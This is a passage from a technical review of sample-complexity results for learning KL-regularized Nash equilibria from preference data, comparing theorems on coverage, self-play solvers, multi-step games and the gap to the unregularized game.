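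The reference-anchored coefficient can also be extremely large for language models. It is at least 1 divided by the data probability of the rarest possible response, because one player may always give that response. If a response has 100 tokens and the data-collecting model has at least two possible choices for each, some response has probability at most 2^(−100), so the coefficient is at least 10³⁰. A developer can establish this without collecting any data, but it shows only that the theorem's sample size would be useless. A version based on how well a structured class generalizes, like the D² coefficient that Zhang and colleagues use, could be much smaller, but checking it would also require confidence that the class contains the true payoff function.

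Reference coverage avoids most of these problems when the developer uses the reference policy to generate both responses in every comparison. C is then 1 by construction and does not need to be estimated. This assumes that C is calculated from the policies that generated the data. Wu and colleagues instead define C using the dataset's empirical distributions, which would make C infinite if any possible response were missing from a finite dataset. Their proof uses the generating policies, so the theorem still gives C = 1 in this case.

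The ratio limit also weakens the objection that unilateral coverage is circular. A developer who knows the reference-anchored coefficient can multiply it by e^η to get an upper bound on the usual unilateral coefficient without finding the equilibrium. The practical obstacles are the coefficient's size and the difficulty of measuring it, and both remain when coverage is anchored to the reference policy.

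### What the simulations tested

Wu and colleagues tested their plug-in approach only in online learning. Each problem had six possible responses, each represented by a random vector of five numbers, and each round drew a new random prompt vector. A random table of 125 numbers determined the preferences. The researchers used η = 1 in the main experiments and repeated each run five times.

The alternatives were optimistic learners, which favor responses that might be good. The original optimistic method for general preferences was too hard to compute, so Wu and colleagues instead drew one or three candidate responses from the current policy and used the winner of a small tournament as the second response in the comparison. For Bradley–Terry preferences, they added uncertainty bonuses of two sizes.

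All the methods had similar regret curves, although the plug-in learner's total regret ended slightly higher. The plug-in learner also converged in further runs at η = 2 and η = 3. To solve each fitted game, the researchers applied the softmax reply formula repeatedly until the policy stopped changing, which worked in every experiment.

These results fit the theory but are only a weak test of it. All the random numbers in the main set-up lie between 0 and 1, and the preference probability is one weighted sum divided by the total of two similar sums. A rough calculation suggests that most preferences are within a few percentage points of 50%. The equilibrium at η = 1 is then very close to the reference policy, so even a learner that made large relative errors would lose little.

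The simulations also provide little evidence on whether the exponential constants are necessary. The online theorem in Wu and colleagues lists a factor of e^η, but the detailed proof gives 4ηe^(3η)(1 + 4η²e^(6η)), which is about 130,000 at η = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁴ at η = 3. Convergence at η = 3 suggests that these factors are very pessimistic for easy random problems, but it does not rule out problems like the one with the rare response R, where a plug-in learner incurs an exponential factor.

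### Which guarantee came first

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their theorem was, to their knowledge, the first offline guarantee for KL-regularized games without pessimism. Wu and colleagues had already proved such a guarantee for preference games in October 2025, with the same 1/ε rate, but Zhang and colleagues do not cite them. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) credits both papers with fast offline rates in preference learning and games.

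The claim by Zhang and colleagues is therefore too broad, because a preference game is a KL-regularized zero-sum game. Their theorem does apply to a larger class of games, with any payoffs between −1 and 1, including games in which swapping the players' responses does not reverse the payoff. It also covers numerical feedback, which the learner fits by least squares, while the theorem of Wu and colleagues covers only binary preference labels. Zhang and colleagues bound the duality gap for both players, and Wu and colleagues bound one player's shortfall. In a preference game where both players use the same policy, these two quantities differ only by a factor of two.

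The results differ more in coverage and in their dependence on η. Wu and colleagues require coverage only of the reference pair, but their published constant grows roughly like η³e^(8η). Zhang and colleagues require coverage of unilateral deviations from the equilibrium, and their constant grows like η + η³. In the earlier example with a million candidates, η = 1, C = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the published theorem of Wu and colleagues requires about 160 million comparisons. After conversion to payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound of Zhang and colleagues requires about 87,000 comparisons times the unilateral coefficient. If that coefficient is 148, as it is for the reference policy with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the total is about 13 million, which is smaller despite the stronger coverage condition. With less rounding in their proof, however, Wu and colleagues would require only about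 124,000 comparisons, fewer than Zhang and colleagues.

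## Several players, several steps and approximate solvers

The fast rates so far apply to two players with opposed interests who each give one response, and they assume the learner can solve the fitted game exactly. Work from 2026 relaxes each of these assumptions, with mixed results.

### Players with differing interests

In a general-sum game, one player's gain is not necessarily another's loss. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* considers m players who see the same prompt and respond at the same time. Each player has its own payoff between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty toward its own reference policy. The dataset records a noisy payoff for every player in each round.

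The paper's algorithm, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), is a plug-in learner. It fits each player's payoff function by least squares, then uses a solver to compute an exact regularized Nash equilibrium of the fitted game. Players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently, so the probability of any combination of responses is the product of the players' probabilities for their own responses.

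Let Z be the estimated payoff minus the true payoff. The proof splits a player's possible gain from deviating into three parts:

1. The gain that the fitted game predicts, which is zero at an exact equilibrium.
2. The true value of the player's best reply minus its estimated value.
3. The estimated value of the learned policy minus its true value.

Part 3 is the average of Z under the learned policies. To first order, part 2 is the negative of the average of Z when the player switches to its estimated best reply and the others keep their learned policies. At the fitted equilibrium, the player's learned policy is that best reply. Since the players choose independently, both averages use the same distribution and cancel. The remaining loss is at most η/2 times a squared payoff error.

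The best-reply identity gives the same result more directly, because a player's learned policy and true best reply are both softmax replies to the same opponents.

Neither argument needs the payoffs to add up to zero, and the paper concludes that the fast rate comes from independence. Zhang and colleagues use skew-symmetry for a separate purpose, to move the payoff error to the true equilibrium. In a general-sum game, each player's payoff function has its own estimation error, so the errors on joint moves no longer cancel between players. GANE's proof leaves the error at the learned policies and uses the softmax ratio limit to relate those policies to the reference policies.

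The theorem assumes reference-anchored coverage, meaning data on any deviation by one player while the others follow their reference policies. With coverage coefficient C and at most |Q| candidate payoff functions per player, the players' total gain from deviating is at most of order

mη exp(ηm) C log(|Q|/δ) / n.

The proof only needs a factor of exp(η(m − 1)), because it converts the opponents' policies but not the deviating player's. At η = 1, that smaller factor is 2.7 for two players, 55 for five and 8,100 for ten.

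This growth can cancel the benefit of requiring only unilateral coverage. Suppose ten players have five options each, and the data come from uniform reference policies. The unilateral coefficient is 5, whereas the coefficient for covering every joint policy is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Multiplying 5 by the exponential factor gives about 40,000 at η = 1 and 330 million at η = 2. No player can choose an option more than five times as often as a uniform policy does, so a more careful bound would not exceed 9.8 million.

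For two players with opposed interests and payoffs between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying the coverage coefficient and the mean squared error is ηe^η in GANE's proof and 4η + 5η³ in that of Zhang and colleagues. GANE's factor is smaller at η = 1 (about 2.7, compared with 9) but larger at η = 10 (about 220,000, compared with 5,000). This comparison is only approximate because the coverage coefficients also differ.

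A small gap is less informative in a general-sum game, because the regularized equilibrium may not be unique. Suppose two players each choose A or B, both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and their reference policies choose A and B with equal probability. At η = 5, there are three regularized equilibria, in which both players choose A 99.3% of the time, both choose B 99.3% of the time, or both choose A and B equally often. All three satisfy GANE's guarantee, but after penalties each player earns about 0.86 in the first two and 0.5 in the third.

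### Correlated policies and the slow rate

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game without a penalty is PPAD-complete, which suggests that no efficient method works for all such games. The same paper therefore proposes a second algorithm, General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent (GAMD), which looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a shared random signal can coordinate the players' choices, and no player gains by deciding to ignore the signal before it is revealed.

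GAMD starts from the same least-squares fit. In each of T rounds, each player plays a softmax reply to the average of the estimated payoffs it has faced so far. GAMD then outputs a uniform mixture of the T joint policies. Players choose independently within each round, but the mixture correlates their choices because a single draw determines which round's policies everyone follows.

The bound on the players' total gain from deviating has an optimization error of order mη log T / T and a statistical error of order

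m √(exp(ηm) C log(|Q|/δ) / n).

The slow rate returns because the two first-order errors are now averaged over different distributions. In the matching game, suppose both players follow a shared signal that selects A half the time and B the other half. The learner overestimates player 1's payoff from (A, A) by 0.1 and estimates everything else correctly. Since (A, A) occurs half the time, the learner overestimates the payoff from following the signal by 0.05. If player 1 ignores the signal and chooses A or B with equal probability, (A, A) occurs only a quarter of the time, so the learner overestimates the payoff from this deviation by 0.025. Player 1's true gain from deviating is therefore 0.025 larger than in the fitted game. Halving the payoff error halves this difference, whereas for a product policy it would cut the bound to a quarter.

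The paper describes this mismatch as a fundamental barrier, but its theorem gives only an upper bound. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so GANE learns such an equilibrium at the fast rate if its solver succeeds. GAMD's slow rate therefore comes from its correlated output, not from the kind of equilibrium it targets.

A strong penalty also makes the Nash equilibrium easy to compute. If the opponents' policies change by a total of d, a player's payoff advantage for one response over another changes by at most d, so the player's softmax reply moves by at most ηd/2. When η(m − 1) is below 2, repeated softmax replies therefore converge to a single equilibrium, and the largest policy error shrinks by a factor of at least 2/[η(m − 1)] each round. This condition holds exactly when the factor exp(η(m − 1)) in GANE's bound is below e² (about 7.4). Computing the equilibrium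 can therefore be hard only at weaker penalties, where GANE's statistical bound is already becoming large.

### Games with an approximate common objective

Some games remain manageable at weaker penalties because a single function approximately describes every player's incentives. In an α-potential game, a player's gain from any deviation differs from the change in this function by at most α. For example, α is zero if all players have the same payoff.

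For these games, Chen and Zhang propose Offline Potential Mirror Descent (OPMD). Each player repeatedly moves its policy part of the way toward its softmax reply under the fitted payoffs. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the joint policy from one randomly chosen round. Unlike GAMD's mixture, this is a product policy. The first-order errors do not cancel exactly, because the policy is not yet a best reply, but the leftover shrinks with more rounds. The expected total gain from deviating is at most of order

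m√m/√T + mα + mη exp(η(m − 1)) C log(|Q|/δ) / n.

Chen and Zhang also analyze a version with an exact solver. Its bound has the same statistical term but does not contain α, so the common objective helps with computation but does not improve the statistical rate.

They note that any finite game fits this framework if α is large enough. However, the mα term does not shrink with more data, and for cyclic preferences it can make the guarantee useless. In the three-response cycle, start with both players choosing y₂ and consider four moves:

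| Move | Player 1's win rate afterwards | Gain to the player who moves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to y₁ | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Player 2 switches to y₃ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 1 switches back to y₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 2 switches back to y₂ | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The gains add up to 1, but the players end where they began, so the common function has not changed. The four mismatches must therefore total 1, so α is at least 1/4. Adding KL penalties does not change this bound, because each player's penalty also returns to its starting value. With two players, the mα term is at least 0.5, yet no policy pair in this game has an unregularized gap above 1/3. But α is zero if the payoff is just the difference between two responses' scores. OPMD's guarantee is thus most useful for preferences that a score can represent.

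### Games with several steps

A conversation or a task with tool calls involves several responses, and early ones affect the situations that later ones respond to. A Markov game represents this as a sequence of H steps. At each step, both players see the current state and respond. Player 1 receives a payoff between −1 and 1, player 2 receives its negative, and the next state depends on both responses.

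Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, extend the plug-in method to these games. Their algorithm, Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium (ROSE), works backward:

1. At the last step, it fits the payoffs by least squares, solves the regularized game in every state and computes each state's value.
2. At the step before, it adds the estimated value of the next state to each observed payoff, fits a function to these totals and solves the games again.
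3. It continues in this way until it reaches the first step.

An error at a late step affects the training targets for every earlier step. Errors in the policies also change which states the players reach, so unilateral coverage now has to include the states that follow any deviation. The theorem bounds the regularized duality gap by a term of order

(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) C_uni log(|Q|/δ) / n.

With five steps (H = 5), H⁵ is about 3,000 and H⁹ is about 2 million. With one step, the powers of η match those of Zhang and colleagues.

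The theorem also has a side condition. Let p be the smallest positive probability that either reference policy gives to any response in any state. (The paper writes α for p.) The condition is

η ≤ 1 / [4H²(1 + η⁻¹ log(1/p))].

Chen and colleagues treat this as a limit on η and use it to show that the ηH⁵ term dominates. But multiplying both sides by 1 + η⁻¹ log(1/p) gives

η + log(1/p) ≤ 1/(4H²) ≤ 1/4.

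If a reference policy can give two different responses in even one state, p is at most 1/2 and log(1/p) is at least 0.69. No positive η then satisfies the condition. Reducing η doesn't help because it also reduces the right side of the original condition. With two equally likely responses and one step, the right side is about 0.0036 at η = 0.01 and 0.00036 at η = 0.001.

As stated in the May 2026 version, the theorem therefore covers only deterministic reference policies, which always give the same response in a given state. Any other response then has an infinite penalty, so both players must follow the reference policy and there is nothing to learn. According to the paper's lay summary, KL regularization alone is enough to stabilize offline learning, but this theorem does not establish that for any multi-step game in which the players have a real choice.

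The condition is probably an artifact of the proof. For one-step games, Zhang and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for any reference policy and any η. The log(1/p) term comes from allowing for an opponent who incurs the largest possible KL penalty at every step. A softmax reply never incurs a penalty larger than the range of payoffs at stake, because its player could avoid the penalty by following the reference policy. A proof that used this fact might not need p.

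Even then, the proof might still need a limit on η. The proof multiplies the probability ratios between the learned and equilibrium policies over all the steps, and the side condition keeps this product below e. If removing the log(1/p) term left η ≤ 1/(4H²), a five-step game would need a KL coefficient of at least 100. The total remaining payoff could vary by at most 10, so the regularized equilibrium would give any response at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as often as the reference policy.

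The difficulty is specific to this offline proof, since the online logarithmic-regret result of Nayak and colleagues also covers multi-step games.

### Solving the fitted game by self-play

An exact solver is a strong assumption even for two players and one step. Zhang and colleagues also analyze a self-play method, which starts both players at the reference policy and updates them together. In round t, let f_t(y) be player 1's estimated payoff for response y against player 2's current policy. Player 1's next policy is

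π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−w) × [π_ref(y) exp(η f_t(y))]^w, where w = 2/(t + 2).

The expression in square brackets is the softmax reply before rescaling. Each update is therefore a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the reply to the opponent. Player 2 makes the same update with the sign of its payoff reversed. The weight on the reply is 1 in the first round, 2/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third, and keeps falling.

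In the three-response cycle at η = 10, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the method moves from the reference policy (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.56, 0.17, 0.27), then to (0.48, 0.18, 0.34) and (0.44, 0.22, 0.34). After six rounds it is at (0.45, 0.25, 0.31), close to the equilibrium at (0.46, 0.24, 0.30).

The falling weight keeps the players from overreacting to each other. In the cycle with a uniform reference policy, full softmax replies, which Wu and colleagues used in their simulations, spiral away from the equilibrium once η exceeds about 10.4.

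Let π̂ be the exact equilibrium of the fitted game and π^(T) the policy pair after T rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of π̂ from π^(T), added over both players, is at most 16η²/(T + 1). Pinsker's inequality turns this into a total difference in probability of at most 8η/√(T + 1). They also show that the duality gap changes by at most three times this difference. The gap of the final policy pair is therefore at most of order

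η/√(T + 1) + (η + η³) C_uni log(|G|/δ) / n.

This guarantee applies to the last policy pair, so a developer does not need to store and average all the earlier ones.

For the optimization error to shrink as fast as 1/n, the number of iterations T has to grow like n². According to an earlier abstract of the paper, linear growth was enough, but the revised theorem does not support that. Other iterative methods have similar requirements. For example, Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent (SOS-MD), which replaces ROSE's exact solver with self-play at each step, has the same side condition.

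| Method | Game | Statistical error | Optimization error | Iterations needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play of Zhang and colleagues | Two players, zero-sum, one step | 1/n | 1/√T | n² |
| SOS-MD | Two players, zero-sum, H steps | 1/n, under the side condition | 1/√T | n² |
| OPMD | m players, near-potential | 1/n, plus a fixed mα | 1/√T | n² |
| GAMD | m players, correlated policies | 1/√n | (log T)/T | About √n |

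With 100,000 comparisons, n² is 10 billion iterations and √n is about 300. GAMD needs far fewer iterations partly because its statistical error is larger, so its optimization error doesn't have to be as small.

The n² iteration count for the self-play of Zhang and colleagues is probably too pessimistic. Their last step assumes that the gap could grow in proportion to the distance from π̂, but the best-reply identity expresses the gap through KL divergences from the true equilibrium, which are roughly quadratic for nearby policies. The final policies and both equilibria stay within a factor of e^(2η) of the reference policy, so the ratios between them are bounded. Standard inequalities then bound the KL divergence of the final policies from the true equilibrium by a multiple of the sum of two other divergences, the optimization error of order 1/T and the statistical error of order 1/n. For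 fixed η and coverage, the gap is therefore of order 1/T + 1/n, so a number of iterations linear in n should be enough.

When the penalty is strong, even fewer iterations are enough. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and η = 1, each round of full softmax replies at least halves the distance to the fitted equilibrium. Thirteen rounds bring the optimization error below 0.001, while the published bound for the damped method requires about 36 million rounds.

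All these counts assume exact updates. In each round, the algorithm computes the average payoff of every possible response against the opponent's whole policy, for every prompt. A language model has far too many possible responses for this, so a developer would have to sample responses and train a network to approximate each new policy. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has no term for the resulting errors.

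## Returning to the game without regularization

A developer may care only about how often people prefer the model's responses to a rival's. The fast rates do not directly bound this win rate, because they apply to the regularized gap, where the opponent is also penalized for leaving the reference policy, as a real rival would not be. A small regularized gap does limit what a rival can gain, but the limit includes a term that only a larger η can reduce, however much data is collected. A larger η also weakens every fast bound.

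### From one gap to the other

Take any policies π₁ and π₂. Let b₁ be player 1's best reply to π₂ when there is no penalty, and let b₂ be player 2's best reply to π₁, also without a penalty. The unregularized gap is then P(b₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₁ ≻ b₂). In the regularized game, the players can still switch to b₁ and b₂, although better deviations usually exist, so

regularized gap ≥ J(b₁, π₂) − J(π₁, b₂).

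Writing out J and moving the KL terms to the other side gives

unregularized gap ≤ regularized gap + (1/η)[KL(b₁ ‖ π_ref) + KL(b₂ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)].

The last two terms only help, so a simpler bound leaves them out. Without a penalty, some best reply always gives a single response y to each prompt, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/π_ref(y)). If p_min is the smallest reference probability of any such response, then

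unregularized gap ≤ regularized gap + (2/η) log(1/p_min).

With p_min = 0.01 and η = 100, the extra term is 0.092, even if the learner has found the regularized equilibrium exactly. In the three-response cycle at η = 10, the response that best exploits the regularized equilibrium, y₃, has reference probability 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.32. The actual unregularized gap is 0.076.

### Long responses and nearby rivals

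For text, p_min can be so small that the bound is useless. If the best reply is a particular response of 100 tokens, and the reference policy gives each token probability 1/2, then log(1/p_min) is about 69 and the extra term is about 139/η. When payoffs are preference probabilities, an unregularized gap is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative unless η exceeds 139. Reducing the extra term to 0.05 requires η to be about 2,800. Doubling the length of the response doubles both values of η.

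This is sometimes too pessimistic. If many different wordings are equally good replies, a rival policy can mix them in proportion to their reference probabilities. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then log(1/m), where m is their combined reference probability. If m is 1%, the divergence is only about 4.6, however long each answer is. But the best reply may not belong to such a set.

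A more useful guarantee limits the rival. Let π̂ be the learned policy and π any rival. Since π is one of the opponents that the regularized shortfall takes into account,

P(π ≻ π̂) ≤ 1/2 + shortfall + (1/η)[KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)].

Suppose a rival draws 16 responses from the reference policy and submits the best one. It gives any response at most 16 times as often as the reference does, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log 16, or about 2.8. At η = 100, its win rate is at most 52.8% plus the shortfall. At η = 10, the limit is 78% plus the shortfall, which offers little protection.

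The inequality also shows that, apart from the shortfall, no rival at least as close to the reference policy as π̂ can win more than half of its comparisons with π̂. The exact regularized equilibrium is therefore an ordinary equilibrium among policies whose KL distance from the reference policy is no greater than its own. In the three-response cycle at η = 10, that distance is about 0.031. Always giving y₃ wins 53.8% of the time against the regularized equilibrium, but that policy's distance is 1.61. Because the distance is an average over prompts, a rival can stay within the limit while departing sharply from the reference policy on a few prompts, if it follows the reference policy on the rest.

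### Two responses and unlimited data

The two-response game shows how much of the extra term is real. Let the reference policy give A and B equally often, and let h = p − 1/2 be A's advantage in preference probability. With unlimited data, the learner finds the regularized equilibrium, in which both players give A with probability σ(ηh). If h is positive, each player could gain h times the probability of giving B by always giving A instead. The unregularized gap is therefore

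2h / (1 + exp(ηh)).

For a fixed h, the gap falls exponentially as η grows. At p = 0.6 it is 0.054 for η = 10 and 0.0008 for η = 55. For any fixed η, however, some contests are close enough that the equilibrium doesn't strongly favor the better response, but not so close that the choice is unimportant. The gap is largest at h = 1.278/η, where it is 0.557/η. At η = 10, 63% of people then prefer A, the equilibrium gives A 78% of the time, and the gap is 0.056.

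The general inequality gives a bound of 1.386/η for this game, about two and a half times the actual worst gap. But the logarithm in the inequality reflects a real effect. If the reference policy gives the better response only 1% of the time, the same calculation shows that the worst gap rises to 5.3/η, while the bound rises to 9.2/η.

To guarantee an unregularized gap of at most ε in every two-response game with a uniform reference policy, η must be at least 0.557/ε, or about 11 when ε = 0.05. This bound does not account for estimation error.

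### What the fast bounds become

Suppose a developer wants an unregularized gap of 0.05 and allows half of it for the extra term. With p_min = 1/2, this requires η = 1.386/0.025, or about 55. That leaves 0.025 for the regularized gap, so each player's regularized shortfall can be at most 0.0125.

Since η has to grow like 1/ε, a sample size proportional to η/ε becomes proportional to 1/ε². In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which has a factor of η + η³, the sample size grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the gap takes 16 times as much data. In Wu and colleagues' theorem, the factor of e^(8η) becomes exponential in 1/ε, so halving the gap roughly squares the number of comparisons.

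The table gives the resulting sample sizes for a million candidate preference functions, a failure probability of 0.05 and coverage coefficients of 1. Larger coefficients multiply these sizes.

| Bound | Growth as ε shrinks | Comparisons for an unregularized gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic bound of Ye and colleagues, with no penalty | 1/ε² | 0.86 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, if only the linear term were needed | 1/ε² | 1.7 million |
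| Zhang and colleagues, as published | 1/ε⁴ | 6.6 billion |
| Wu and colleagues, with less rounding | Exponential in 1/ε | 7 × 10⁵⁶ |
| Wu and colleagues, as published | Exponential in 1/ε | 3 × 10²⁰² |

The pessimistic argument works without a KL penalty, so it needs no conversion, and it gives the smallest proven figure. The coverage coefficients in these theorems differ, but ordinary differences in coverage would not close a several-thousand-fold gap. The exponential figures are also not very informative about the two-response game, because no policy there can give a response more than twice as often as a uniform reference policy does.

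The multi-step theorem of Chen and colleagues cannot be converted at all, because its side condition rules out a large η.

### Why the bounds must grow with η

A better proof might remove the η³ term, but the bound would still have to grow at least linearly in η. Suppose a theorem guaranteed a regularized gap of at most a constant times √η/n for every η. In a two-response game, setting η = 2.77/ε would make the extra term ε/2. About 1/ε^1.5 comparisons would then bring the regularized gap below ε/2, so the unregularized gap would be at most ε.

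That is too few comparisons to distinguish a game in which A has an advantage of 2ε from one in which B does. For any pair of policies, the unregularized gaps in the two games sum to 4ε, so no output can have a gap below 2ε in both. A learner that always achieves ε must therefore identify the game. Telling a 60% preference from a 40% preference takes about 65 comparisons at 95% confidence, and telling 51% from 49% takes about 6,800. The number grows like 1/ε², which contradicts the supposed theorem for small ε. The same argument excludes any power of η below 1.

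The regularized game has a lower bound of its own. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, compares two problems for a single learner in which opposite actions are better. Applied to the two-response game, Liu's inequality states that if A's advantage is h in one game and −h in the other, then for any policy a player's regularized losses in the two games add up to at least

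(2/η) log cosh(ηh/2).

If h is about 1/(4√n), a learner with n comparisons often cannot tell the games apart. Adding both players' losses then shows that, in at least one game, the expected regularized gap is at least about (1/η) log cosh(η/(8√n)). Since log cosh v is close to v²/2 when v is small and close to v when v is large, this bound is about η/(128n) when η is far below √n and about 1/(8√n) when η is far above it. A preference game can therefore have a fast 1/n rate only while the penalty is strong relative to the amount of data.

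This construction works because each player's best reply in a two-response game does not depend on the opponent. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) uses a similar construction for games without regularization. In that construction, the second player has no effect on the payoffs, so the 1/ε² lower bound for a single learner carries over. Neither construction can capture an increase in sample complexity that comes from the players' responses to each other. The η³ term comes from those responses, so the right power of η for games could be anywhere from 1 to 3.

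### Where the fast rate stops

For a single learner that observes numerical scores, the answer is nearly complete. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider S prompts and A possible responses, with data from the reference policy. C* is again the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy. Their pessimistic algorithm lowers the average scores by the same kind of penalty as Rashidinejad and colleagues use, then outputs the softmax policy for the result. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its loss is

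- ηSAC*/n when η is below √(n/(SAC*))
- √(SAC*/n) when η is above that threshold.

Both cases have matching lower bounds. With 10 prompts, 10 responses, C* = 4 and a million samples, the threshold is η = 50. The loss is of order 0.004 at η = 10 and 0.02 at η = 50. It is still of order 0.02 at η = 500, where the fast-rate formula alone would give 0.2.

The hard problems differ on either side of the threshold. Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy gives every response some probability, so Ji and colleagues use many responses whose scores are slightly above or below average, and each one the learner misjudges adds to the loss. Under a weak penalty, they use problems in which several responses tie for best. Suppose 10 of 30 responses tie and the reference policy gives all 30 equal probability. An unregularized optimum can put all its probability on one of the ten, 30 times as much as the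 reference policy does. The regularized optimum spreads its probability over all ten however weak the penalty becomes, so C* is only 3. The data appear to cover the optimum well, but the learner still has to separate good responses from bad among 30 candidates.

When the penalty is weak, these problems give a lower bound √A times the earlier one from Zhao and colleagues. The number of samples needed still depends on η when the learner can choose which responses to try. In the online problem with K options, the lower bound of Ji and colleagues implies that the learner needs about ηK/ε samples when the penalty is strong.

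In all these results, the two rates are equal when ε is about 1/η. Approximating the unregularized optimum to within ε requires η to be about 1/ε, so a learner that uses the penalty only for this purpose gets no improvement from the fast rate.

Liu makes this point for decisions over many steps. The learner can request a sample of what follows any of K combinations of situation and action, and H is the effective number of steps. Liu proves that, when ε is not too large, the smallest number of samples that suffices is about KH³ times the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With a uniform reference policy, the regularized optimum is within (H/η) log A of the unregularized one, where A is the number of actions. Setting η so that this difference equals ε recovers the known unregularized rate, KH³/ε². In simulations with H = 40, the plug-in learner's loss fell like 1/√N while N,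 the number of samples per combination, was below about η²H³, and like 1/N beyond that.

### Moving the reference policy

A developer can move the reference policy instead of weakening the penalty. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) computes the regularized equilibrium, makes it the new reference policy and repeats. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does much the same with magnetic mirror descent, a method from *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) that pulls each update toward a fixed "magnet" policy. Wang and colleagues periodically replace the magnet with the latest regularized equilibrium.

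In the two-response game, one round adds ηh to the logit of A. The next round starts from the new reference policy and adds ηh again. After k rounds, A has probability

σ(logit r + kηh),

which is exactly the equilibrium of a single round at kη. Fifty-five rounds at η = 1 give the same policy as one round at η = 55. The same is true whenever the payoff is the difference between two responses' scores.

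With cyclic preferences, the results are similar but not identical. In the three-response cycle, two rounds at η = 10 give (0.37, 0.24, 0.38), with an unregularized gap of 0.043, while one round at η = 20 gives (0.40, 0.26, 0.34), with a gap of 0.048. The gap can also grow during a round. The first round at η = 10 raises it from 0.067 to 0.076, even though the KL divergence from the even mixture to the policy falls from 0.070 to 0.039. Liu and colleagues prove that this divergence from the unregularized equilibrium to the current policy never increases.

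The advantage of many rounds is computational. Under Liu and colleagues' bound for their solver, each step cuts the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at least a third when the KL coefficient is 1. At a coefficient of 0.01, the guaranteed cut is only 0.01%, so halving the divergence could take about 7,000 steps. A hundred rounds at a coefficient of 1 can therefore take much less computation than one round at 0.01 that gives the same result.

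The convergence theorem in *COMAL* assumes that some unregularized equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. In any such equilibrium, every response must win exactly half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, since otherwise a player would drop it. For a language model, this would have to hold even for incoherent and irrelevant text. The assumption is stronger than necessary in the two-response game, where the method converges even though the only equilibrium puts all its probability on the better response.

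*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids the penalty but makes the same assumption. In each round, its method takes a provisional step using the previous payoffs, then repeats the step using payoffs against the provisional policy. After an initial period, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially. The bound on the length of the initial period grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability, which is at most 0.001 if there are 1,000 responses.

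All three convergence results assume known preferences. If a developer fits a preference function once and then moves the reference policy each round, estimation errors accumulate. In the two-response game, the policy after k rounds has the same error as a single-round policy at kη, so the statistical bound at kη applies. In general, each move can multiply the reference coverage coefficient of Wu and colleagues by as much as e^(2η). Collecting new comparisons after each move could prevent this, but the problem would no longer be offline.

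*COMAL* also includes a test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for up to 42 rounds. The model won more than half of its comparisons against models trained with DPO and two iterative methods. This is encouraging, but beating a few other models is much weaker evidence than a guarantee against every policy.

### Reasons to want the regularized equilibrium

Some researchers treat the regularized equilibrium as the goal rather than as an approximation to the unregularized one. For example, the method in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) is designed to learn the regularized equilibrium. On that view, the extra term in the conversion is not an error, and η can stay fixed as the dataset grows.

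One reason to make the regularized equilibrium the goal is that the players' payoffs may be uncertain. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) presents the quantal response equilibrium as an extension of the Nash equilibrium to imperfectly known payoffs. If Gumbel noise is added to each option's payoff and a player picks the option with the highest noisy payoff, the choice probabilities follow a softmax. When the players all choose this way and the reference policy is uniform, the result is the regularized equilibrium, and 1/η sets the size of the noise. However, the same paper also uses its solver to reach the unregularized equilibrium, so the theory does not settle which equilibrium should be the goal.

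The regularized optimum also has a Bayesian interpretation, which Liu uses for single-learner problems. The reference policy is a prior over responses, the factor exp(ηf(y)) acts as evidence that y is a good response, and the softmax policy is the posterior. If the regularized loss is ε, the learned policy has a KL divergence of ηε from this posterior. A loss of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a divergence of 0.01 at η = 1, but at η = 100 it corresponds to a divergence of 1, which is a large difference between policies. Approximating the posterior to a fixed KL divergence thus requires a smaller ε as η grows.

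For a developer, the limit on rivals may be the most practical argument. A guarantee against every possible rival would depend on the least reliable preference estimates, which are for responses unlike those in the data. A guarantee against rivals near the reference policy depends much less on those estimates, and the regularized equilibrium provides it without an extra term. For this argument to hold, the developer must choose η according to how far they can trust the preference data.

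Liu and colleagues object that the regularized equilibrium no longer guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against any policy, which is the property that made the preference game attractive. They say the KL terms were added to stabilize training. Wang and colleagues add that a strong penalty can lead to an equilibrium that does not reflect what people prefer.

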